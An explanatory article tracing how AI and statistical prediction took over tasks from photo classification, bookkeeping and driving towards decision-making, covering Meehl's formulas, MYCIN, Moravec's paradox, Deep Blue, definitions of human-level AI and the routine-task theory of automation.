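# How AI capability has spread from photo classification, driving and bookkeeping towards human-level decision-making

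## Tasks, decisions and what "human level" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human intelligence. Since the 1950s, these systems have taken on one kind of human work after another, though not in the order most people expected. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, when no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. Programs now sort photographs, drive cars and keep accounts, three kinds of work that people have often called menial. People still disagree about whether the same progress will lead to machines that make complex decisions on their own and as well as people do. They disagree partly because they use "job", "decision" and "human level" in several senses.

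### Tasks, occupations and adoption

A task is one unit of work, such as entering an invoice under the right heading in a firm's accounts. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, but also chases late payers, explains the tax bill to the owner and notices when money is missing. The O*NET database lists the tasks in around 800 US occupations, and much research on automation starts from it.

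Counting tasks instead of occupations can greatly change estimates of automation risk. In the best-known case, recounted in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), Frey and Osborne scored 702 US occupations as wholes and arrived at a figure of 47% at high risk of computerisation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn then accounted for how tasks vary within each occupation, and their figures for the mostly rich countries of the OECD were 9–14%. Most of the gap comes from the unit of counting rather than from a different view of what computers could do.

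Task counts also mislead because employers do not hire by the task. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate a task from the rest of the job. When the cost is low, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over the task and leaves a narrower human job. When the cost is high, the bundle is strong, and AI helps with the task while the person stays in the job. A summary of Garicano's work from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle, since radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases as well as reading scans.

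The order of tasks also matters. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a model by Demirer and colleagues in which AI takes over consecutive steps, so whether a firm automates a task depends partly on the tasks next to it. Firms then regroup the remaining tasks. Recent theory, reviewed in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), treats job boundaries as shifting with coordination costs. So even if a machine can do 60% of a bookkeeper's tasks, firms will not necessarily need 60% fewer bookkeepers.

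People may not use a system even when it is capable of a task. Capability is what a system can do when someone tries it, and adoption is how much people use it. In March 2026, Anthropic compared the two for language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It measured capability with an existing estimate of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up. A task counted in full if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, and counted half if the model needed extra software. On that measure, 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations was exposed to language models, while actual use of Claude, Anthropic's own model, covered 33%.

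The comparison is rough because the exposure ratings reflect the language models of early 2023 and the usage figure covers only Anthropic's own products. Still, Anthropic attributes the gap to ordinary obstacles: legal limits, software that does not connect, and the need for a person to check the output. For example, a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it.

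### The parts of a decision

When a small plumbing firm buys $86 of copper pipe, a person or program has to read the supplier, date and amount on the receipt and file it under materials in the firm's accounts. This is classification, because the receipt contains the information needed to choose among headings that already exist.

Then $5,000 arrives from a customer with no invoice number. It may be payment for a finished bathroom, which is income, or a deposit for a kitchen the firm has not started, which means the firm still owes the work. The bank statement looks the same either way, so the bookkeeper has to find the contract or ring the customer. Working out which it is takes interpretation and more context than the receipt needed, but there is still a correct way to record the payment.

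Deciding whether to borrow to buy a second van is a different sort of problem, because no document contains the answer. Someone must notice that a decision is needed, perhaps because the firm keeps turning work away. Someone must list the options, which include leasing, hiring a van by the day, passing jobs to a subcontractor and doing nothing. Someone must then predict what each option would lead to, judge how good those outcomes would be, act, and answer for the result.

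Economists usually concentrate on the middle of that list. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, write the problem as choosing an action *x* from a set of possible actions *X*. The payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) depends on the action and on *θ*, the state the world turns out to be in. A prediction is a signal *s* that changes how likely each state appears, giving the probabilities *F*(*θ*|*s*). The best choice is the action with the highest expected payoff:

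max over *x* in *X* of ∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ*|*s*)

The van decision has two possible states, enough new work or too little. Suppose that buying the van gains the firm $40,000 if there is enough work, which has a 60% chance, and loses it $30,000 if there is too little, which has a 40% chance. Not buying leaves the firm where it is. The expected gain from buying is 0.6 × $40,000 − 0.4 × $30,000 = $24,000 − $12,000 = $12,000, so on these figures the firm should buy.

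The 60% is a prediction. It could come from the owner's hunch or from a program that has analyzed data from thousands of plumbing firms. A better forecast can reverse the choice, because the expected gain turns negative if the probability is below about 43%. Judging whether the firm can bear the loss is valuation, and even an excellent forecast of demand can't settle it. If the firm has $20,000 in the bank and no other credit, losing $30,000 would force it to close. The owner might consider closure as bad as losing $70,000. The expected result is then $24,000 − $28,000, or minus $4,000, so this firm should not buy the van, even though a richer firm with the same forecast should.

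Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this step "judgment". In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they explain that knowing the chance of rain is little use to someone who does not know how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella. Similarly, a program can estimate the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, but the bank also has to work out how much it would lose by refusing an honest payment or accepting a fraudulent one.

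The 2019 model assumes that only humans can do the valuing. The three economists defended this by noting that AI at the time could work out a person's preferences only in rudimentary experiments in closed settings. The assumption looks weaker now, because a system with access to the plumber's past choices could predict, perhaps well, how the plumber would feel about the debt. It would still be predicting a valuation, though, and the prediction would be wrong if it didn't match what the plumber cares about.

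An independent decision is one that a system makes and carries out without a person approving it first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. Agents here are language models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or files. An "approver" gets a request before the agent does anything consequential, while an "observer" can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. The two roles can blur in practice, for example when an owner clicks "approve" on forty payments a day without reading them.

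Approval also differs from reversibility, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes clear. A system's designers decide who reviews an action and who is accountable for it, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. A bookkeeper can refile a receipt in a minute, while a signed loan binds the plumbing firm for years, whether a person or an AI system sent the form.

### Human level, compared with whom?

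Saying that a machine has reached "human level" means almost nothing without specifying the task, the people it is compared with and the help they may use. A program that is better at bookkeeping than a plumber may be far worse than a chartered accountant with modern software.

Even on a fixed task, the testing conditions can decide the result. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same questions about the same images. People got 66.9% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and 13 of the models beat them. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, their score rose to 81.0%, and only 6 models did better. Several of the models were small or old, so these counts don't show how the best systems compare with people. An earlier published human score on a set of questions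 about small details in large images was about 99%. Kang's participants scored 61% at best on a sample of those questions, with the images at a fixed size and no way to zoom in.

Published comparisons often leave such things out. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this type, and 52 gave no human score. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.) In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human comparisons across AI testing and judged existing methods too loose and too poorly documented to support many claims of "super-human" performance.

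Researchers also disagree about which humans to compare AI with. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues complain that researchers often test whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students or online crowd workers. They propose a scale based on the whole world population, where each level up divides the number of people who succeed by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, a question that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Because nobody has tested the whole world, they use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples, which introduces its own errors. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult" instead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for a system that can do most of what human minds can do.

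The most widely used attempt to clarify what "human level" means is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades performance, generality and autonomy separately. Above the lowest AI level, its performance grades measure a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English.

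| Performance level | Standard | Example on a narrow task, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer |
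| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. AlphaFold was superhuman but narrow. By contrast, Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general but only "emerging", because it wrote competent short essays but was weak at most other tasks.

Their autonomy scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert that leads the work, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people don't have to use them. A learner may have to take a driving test in an ordinary car long after cars can drive themselves. Similarly, a system could forecast the van's earnings better than any accountant and still have no authority to sign for the loan.

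The scheme has gaps, some of which its creators admit. They did not say which tasks count towards generality or what share of them a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that the scheme divides generality into only two categories, narrow and general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the scheme does not fully specify how percentiles relate to levels.

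Whether a system counts as "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose using a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. That group suits tests of memory or attention, but not of tax accounting, where the median adult scores close to zero. Burnell and colleagues also want people and machines to have the same instructions, answer format and tools. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Morris and colleagues had pointed out that the fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a human driver with modern safety aids, since that is what the car would replace.

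A stricter definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and proven forecasters. As set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be commercially available and must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, so the limit is $200 for work that a $40-an-hour bookkeeper does in an hour. The panel's median expert expected such a system by 2050, if it comes this century.

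This standard is demanding, and it specifies the people, the tasks and the price. It does not require that anyone adopt the system or let it act without approval. It also allows the system to fall short on 10% of tasks. If decisions about borrowing and hiring make up 5% of a manager's tasks, a system could meet the definition and still be bad at both.

### Photographs, bookkeeping and driving

Given these distinctions, the three "menial" kinds of work look quite different from one another. Classifying photographs depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people have but cannot state as rules. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of recognising faces, which nearly everyone can do but hardly anyone can explain. Yet the result is easy to check, at least where people agree on the label, and the label has no effect until a person or another program acts on it.

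Bookkeeping looked like the reverse. Much of it follows written rules, and spreadsheets took over the recalculating in the late 1970s, which fits the rule economists later proposed that machines take over routine work first. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the interpretation is much harder. If the plumber's bookkeeper records the $5,000 deposit as income, the columns still add up, and the mistake may surface only when a tax inspector asks about it. A person usually has time to review the books before then.

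Driving combines a written traffic code with tacit skills, such as guessing whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Collisions are obvious, but most poor driving decisions don't cause one, so judging a driver takes a great many miles. A self-driving car also has to predict and act continuously, without pausing for someone to approve each use of the brake.

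## 1954 to 1997: programs that judged like experts but could not see

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether trained experts or simple formulas are better at forecasting what people will do. Parole boards, psychiatrists and college admissions offices routinely make such forecasts, such as whether a prisoner will offend again or a patient will recover after electroshock treatment. Meehl called a prediction clinical if an expert reached it by thinking over the evidence, and statistical if it came from a fixed procedure, such as adding up points, that gives the same answer whoever follows it.

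The oldest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 men who had left Illinois prisons on parole. He listed 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five, as Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, and one of them was right about only 30% of the men expected to break parole, compared with 51% for Burgess's count. The psychiatrists did roughly as well as the count on the men they expected to behave, but left many cases undecided.

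Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with a formula's by 1954. In every one, the formula did as well as the experts or better, even though the experts often had more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after reading a thick file on each student and interviewing them. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's school grades. It predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

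In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly picked out 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists picked out 52%. The scale did better by combining its items in a fixed way, not by using better data. Some of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character.

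### Why crude formulas do well

The formulas did not even have to be good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) studied formulas with crudely chosen weights. A "proper" linear model weights each measure to fit past cases as closely as possible, while an "improper" one sets the weights more crudely, for instance by making them all equal.

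Suppose a university is choosing between two applicants. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. The two measures use different scales, so the university divides each applicant's distance from the average by the typical spread (the standard deviation), then adds the two results. If test scores average 650 with a spread of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a spread of 0.25, the first applicant gets 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53. The second gets 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20 and ranks higher.

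Dawes compared this method with human judges on five datasets. The numbers below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dawes and a colleague chose the size of the random weights by chance but fixed their direction, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
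|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

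Equal weights beat the average judge in all five. One reason is that changing the weights changes the ranking less than one might expect. If *X* and *Y* are two unrelated measures on the same scale, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data when there are few past cases. Dawes estimated that it takes 15 or 20 cases per measure for fitted weights to do better than equal ones.

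People know which measures matter and in which direction, but they have trouble combining them. In one study that Dawes cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. A formula using the features the doctors had recorded predicted how long patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

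The formulas were still not very accurate. A university dean complained that Dawes's formula had a correlation of only 0.4 with professors' later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in the ratings and the committee for 4%. Dawes replied that 16% was better than 4%, and asked why anyone thought the rest could be predicted at all.

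The formulas also left people to decide how much each aim mattered. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate how well each bullet would meet those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how much stopping an attacker should count against sparing bystanders, so the researchers proposed weighting the aims equally, which was itself a value judgment. The city council accepted the bullet that scored highest.

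### 136 studies and a broken leg

The largest review of this early evidence, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. It covered 136 studies in areas including medical diagnosis, success in jobs and training, business failure and parole. In an earlier summary of the same studies, Grove and Meehl counted 64 in which the formula was clearly better, 64 in which the two were about equal and 8 in which the experts were clearly better. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

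The 8 studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common. Years of experience made little difference to how well the experts did. Unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than fitted formulas. This need not contradict Dawes, who put his measures on a common scale before adding them and warned that adding raw scores would be nonsense.

Meehl himself described the best-known objection to prediction by formula. A formula based on past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, but the formula still gives 90%. Experts often say that their work is full of such cases. Dawes knew of a hospital in Ann Arbor that gave up a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although he had never heard of a clinician who did better.

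Meehl replied that overruling the formula is also a prediction, so experts' exceptions can be checked for accuracy. If they turn out worse than the formula, he argued, the experts should stop making them. The review of 136 studies gives this reply some support. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, so they could notice exceptions such as a broken leg, but they rarely predicted more accurately than the formula. The reply is weaker where rare cases account for most of the harm. Noticing one fatal drug allergy in a thousand patients hardly changes a doctor's percentage of correct predictions, but it matters a great deal to that patient.

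Recht takes the objection further and argues that the scoring all but guarantees the formula's success. Take everyone with the same recorded data, and let *q* be the share of them for whom the event happens. A common penalty for a forecast *p* is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty for the group is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and it is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If 80 of 100 prisoners with identical records stay out of trouble, the best forecast for each of them is 80%, with an average penalty of 0.16. Someone who says 100% for all of them averages 0.20. An expert can beat 0.16 only by knowing something that is not in the record.

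The argument applies only to the best possible rule for a given set of data, so studies are still needed to show that a rough points system will beat a psychiatrist who has spent an hour with the patient. But Recht is right that the comparison works only under narrow conditions. It needs a short list of possible outcomes, a future that resembles the past, and data that a formula can use. Somebody had to look at the patient and write down "withdrawn" before anyone could apply the formula. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he never proposed doing without them.

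### Simon's forecast and Dreyfus's objection

Meehl's formulas were all simple enough for a clerk to apply with a pencil. The researchers who began writing AI programs in the mid-1950s were much more ambitious. Some of them thought that anyone who could write a program that played great chess would have found the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

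Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, traces it to a 1960 essay. The forecast was badly wrong by either date, because even in the mid-1980s no machine could clean a house or hold an ordinary conversation.

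The essay around that sentence is more careful. Simon distinguished what machines could do from what firms would use them for, and he expected firms to use them where their advantage over people was greatest. He expected people to keep work in rough and varied surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving. In another passage, which Langlois (2002) quotes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon lists the flexible use of the senses and hands, and even of legs on rough ground, among people's greatest remaining advantages. The date he predicted was far too early, but he was fairly accurate about which work machines would take over last.

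Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, remarked in 1961 that long calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition and judgment were hard. He suspected that recognising patterns would take a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. The neural networks that learned to classify photographs half a century later fit that description fairly well.

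The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough attack in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that the programs of the time followed explicit rules to search long lists of possibilities, and that people mostly do not think that way. A good chess player sees at once that one corner of the board matters, without first checking the rest. A listener understands an ambiguous sentence from the situation. Dreyfus thought that nobody could write this sense of what matters as a list of rules, because each rule would need further rules about when it applied. He therefore considered early successes on simple problems weak evidence of progress towards the final goal, like climbing a tree to get closer to the moon.

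Muehlhauser expected to side with the report's critics, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI of the 1960s. He also notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer running that kind of program. Dreyfus had a strong case that explicit rules could not capture tacit knowledge, but that does not rule out a computer learning it from millions of examples.

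### MYCIN

One of the best results of the rule-based approach was MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of its several hundred rules was roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative (it turns pink in a standard laboratory stain), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, at a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*, a genus of gut bacteria.

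The program worked backwards from its goal. To test whether an organism was *Bacteroides*, it found the rules that led to that conclusion and checked their conditions one by one. If another rule could establish a condition, the program tried that rule. Otherwise it displayed a question for the doctor.

The 0.6 is a "certainty factor", a number the specialists chose to express how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. If the laboratory was 0.8 certain that the organism grew without oxygen, and fully certain of the rule's other conditions, the rule contributed 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program multiplied the second rule's contribution by the gap between the first and 1, then added the result to the first. For example, if one rule contributed 0.6 and another contributed 0.7 because the infection seemed to have entered from the gut, the combined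 certainty was 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88.

Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: one from MYCIN, five from infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, three from less senior doctors and a student, and the treatment the patient actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing which was MYCIN's. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The Stanford specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

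The test covered only ten cases, so the gap between MYCIN and the best specialist means little. The judges also rated only the prescriptions, not whether patients recovered. Still, MYCIN did at least as well as Stanford's specialists on a task that takes a doctor years to learn. The scores were low for everyone, which also shows how much specialists disagreed with one another.

Doctors never used MYCIN to treat patients. It covered only a few kinds of infection, so a doctor would have had to suspect one of them already. It ran on a type of large research computer that few hospitals had, and it had no link to patients' records, so someone had to type in each patient's details, which could take half an hour. It was also unclear who would be liable for a bad recommendation. And before MYCIN could apply its rule about rod-shaped organisms, a person had to look through a microscope and identify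 the organism's shape.

Narrower systems did go into daily use. R1, a program that worked out the parts needed for customers' computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. According to figures Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The method suited computer orders because engineers could state most of what they knew about the parts, but it did not suit face recognition, a skill people have without being able to explain it.

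### Moravec's paradox

By then robots had shown how hard this was. Shakey, a celebrated Stanford robot of around 1970, could barely get down a straight corridor. In 1979 a camera-guided cart built by the roboticist Hans Moravec took about five hours to cross a room with chairs in it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox, and economists have used it to rate how easily machines could take over different occupations.

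Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals that saw or moved badly tended to die young, so natural selection improved those abilities over hundreds of millions of years. They now work so well that people do not notice how much computation goes into catching a ball. Abstract reasoning is, in Moravec's estimate, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

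The explanation is appealing but hard to test, and there are reasons to doubt it. The heart evolved over hundreds of millions of years, yet people were building pumps in antiquity, so an ability's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Language is a bigger problem for the theory, because it evolved recently, yet computers could classify photographs well before they could hold a conversation. A defender can answer that language depends on much older knowledge of the physical world, as Moravec believed reasoning does, but then the theory would fit almost any order of events.

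The examples may also mislead. Nobody took a fair sample of human tasks and compared how hard they are for people and machines. Chess and walking became famous because they were surprising, while tasks that are easy for both, or hard for both, attract no attention. A simpler explanation is that machines learn quickly when they have plenty of examples. People have put enormous amounts of text and many photographs online, but hardly anyone has recorded what a hand feels as it ties a shoelace. If that is the main reason, the gap should narrow as robots collect more data, however long ago the skill evolved.

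The gap has narrowed, though not only because of data. As of late 2026, the paradox no longer holds for recognising what is in a photograph. It has also weakened for walking, as Boston Dynamics began selling a four-legged robot in 2020 that climbs stairs and crosses rough ground. It still holds fairly well for handling varied objects in unfamiliar places, a large part of the work that Simon expected people to keep.

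### Deep Blue

Chess makes none of these demands. The whole situation fits on 64 squares, the rules define every legal move, and everyone agrees that winning is better than losing. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games in New York, forty years after Simon had predicted that a computer would become champion within ten.

Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. It tried each possible move, then each reply, and so on, and scored the positions at the end of each line. The score combined thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. Engineers had tuned the weight of each feature with help from grandmasters. The program then worked back from these scores, assuming that Kasparov would always choose the reply worst for the machine, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

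Strong human players don't play this way. As Dawes noted in 1979, a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert, but knows which ones to look at. So Dreyfus had been right about how people play, but a machine could beat the best of them without playing that way. The early hope that chess would reveal the general principles of intelligence also failed, because Deep Blue's methods were of little use for ordinary tasks such as recognising a cat. Deep Blue could not see the chessboard either. During the match, one of its programmers sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and moved the pieces for the machine.

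## 2003 to 2013: the rule that routine work is automated first

Deep Blue won at chess because its engineers could turn everything that mattered on the board into rules and scores. A few years later, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built a general theory of work on much the same idea. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, they argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in tasks that need problem-solving or complicated communication. They credited Herbert Simon's 1960 essay with many of the ideas. Over the next decade, their theory became a standard way for economists to explain which jobs computers had changed.

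### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor and colleagues started with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following holes punched in cards. They thought modern computers were far faster but still, like the loom, carried out stored instructions exactly and worked on symbols that stood for something else. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules.

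A task is routine in this sense if someone can write down the rules for doing it, whether or not it is easy or dull. A commuter may find the drive to work routine, but these economists classed it as non-routine because nobody could write down its rules. They also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gave a two-by-two grid.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make people more productive. |
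| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Machines replace much of the labour. | Cleaning buildings, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

Record-keeping, the core of bookkeeping, was the standard example of routine cognitive work. Nineteenth-century office technology had created clerical jobs because it increased the demand for records, which only people could keep then. Computers increased the demand again but could also keep the records themselves.

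The grid does not include classifying photographs. The task was non-routine by the definition because nobody could describe the visual processing as a set of rules. The same was true of another example in the paper, reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Classifying photographs fits neither row well, since recognising a cat is hardly manual work and has little in common with legal writing.

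The category of non-routine cognitive work grouped medical diagnosis with managing people. But MYCIN, a program that followed explicit rules, had chosen antibiotics about as well as Stanford's specialists in 1979. So part of a doctor's work was already routine by the economists' own definition, at least after somebody had examined the patient and typed in the findings.

The theory behind the grid fits in one equation. Output *Q* depends on routine labour *R*, computer power *C* and non-routine labour *N*:

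*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1 − *β*) × *N*^*β*

Here *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Because *R* and *C* are added together, a firm will not pay a clerk more for an hour of filing than a computer would cost to do the same filing. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls with their price.

Non-routine work becomes more valuable at the same time. Suppose that *β* is one half, and that routine input (*R* + *C*) and non-routine labour are both 100. Output is √(100 × 100) = 100. If cheap computers raise routine input to 400, output rises to √(400 × 100) = 200, and one extra unit of non-routine labour now adds about 1 to output instead of 0.5. People therefore move from routine to non-routine work. This assumes that neither kind of work can fully replace the other. For example, a firm with perfect records still needs someone to decide what to do about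 a customer who won't pay.

### What happened to American jobs, 1960 to 1998

This argument could be circular, since "routine" tasks are by definition the ones that a programmed machine can do. Autor and colleagues therefore needed a separate measure of how routine each job was. They took it from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Examiners from the US Department of Labor had visited workplaces for the dictionary and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. The economists picked five of these scales and combined them with data on how many people held each job. They set the 1960 average at 50 on every scale, so later figures show how far the mix of jobs had moved since then.

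| Kind of task | Rating that stood for it | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | Coordinating eyes, hands and feet | 46.2 | 41.3 |

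Both kinds of routine work grew during the 1960s. Routine cognitive work began to shrink in the 1970s, when firms started investing heavily in computers, and routine manual work followed in the 1980s.

Many other things changed in those decades, so the economists also compared 140 industries with one another. For every 10 percentage points more routine an industry's work was in 1960, the share of its workers using a computer in 1997 was about 13 points higher on average. The link was loose, and accounted for only a tenth of the variation in how industries ranked. The industries that computerised fastest also moved furthest away from routine tasks. In the 1990s, the score for mathematical reasoning rose within industries at an average rate of 2.5 points a decade, but the fitted line implies a rise of only 0.1 for an industry whose computer use did not grow. The same comparison for the 1960s,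 before most firms had computers, showed no significant relationship.

Jobs also changed while keeping their names. In 1976 a government careers handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. The 2000 edition described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

The measures were crude. Finger dexterity is an odd stand-in for routine manual work, since non-routine jobs such as watch repair need it too. When the economists tried broader combinations of ratings, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s. Non-routine manual work shrank in every decade, fastest in the 1960s, which the theory did not explain. But the main pattern held up under many checks, including separate estimates for men and women and for workers with the same level of education. It is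 good evidence of how programmed computers changed American work up to 1998, but it could not show that machines would always need a programmer to spell out the rules.

### Polanyi's paradox and the left turn

The argument that some tasks would stay with people came from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was driving, which nobody can learn by studying the theory of the motor car. If people cannot state the rules they follow, programmers cannot write those rules into a computer, so the task stays with people however cheap computers become. Autor named this problem Polanyi's paradox in 2014.

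*The new division of labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004) applied this to a left turn across oncoming traffic. A driver has to judge the speed of the approaching cars, watch for pedestrians on the far side and guess whether another driver is slowing down to let them through. Levy and Murnane wrote that with so many factors involved, "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quoted the passage to show how fast the technology had advanced, because Google had announced in October 2010 that several of its Toyota Priuses could drive themselves.

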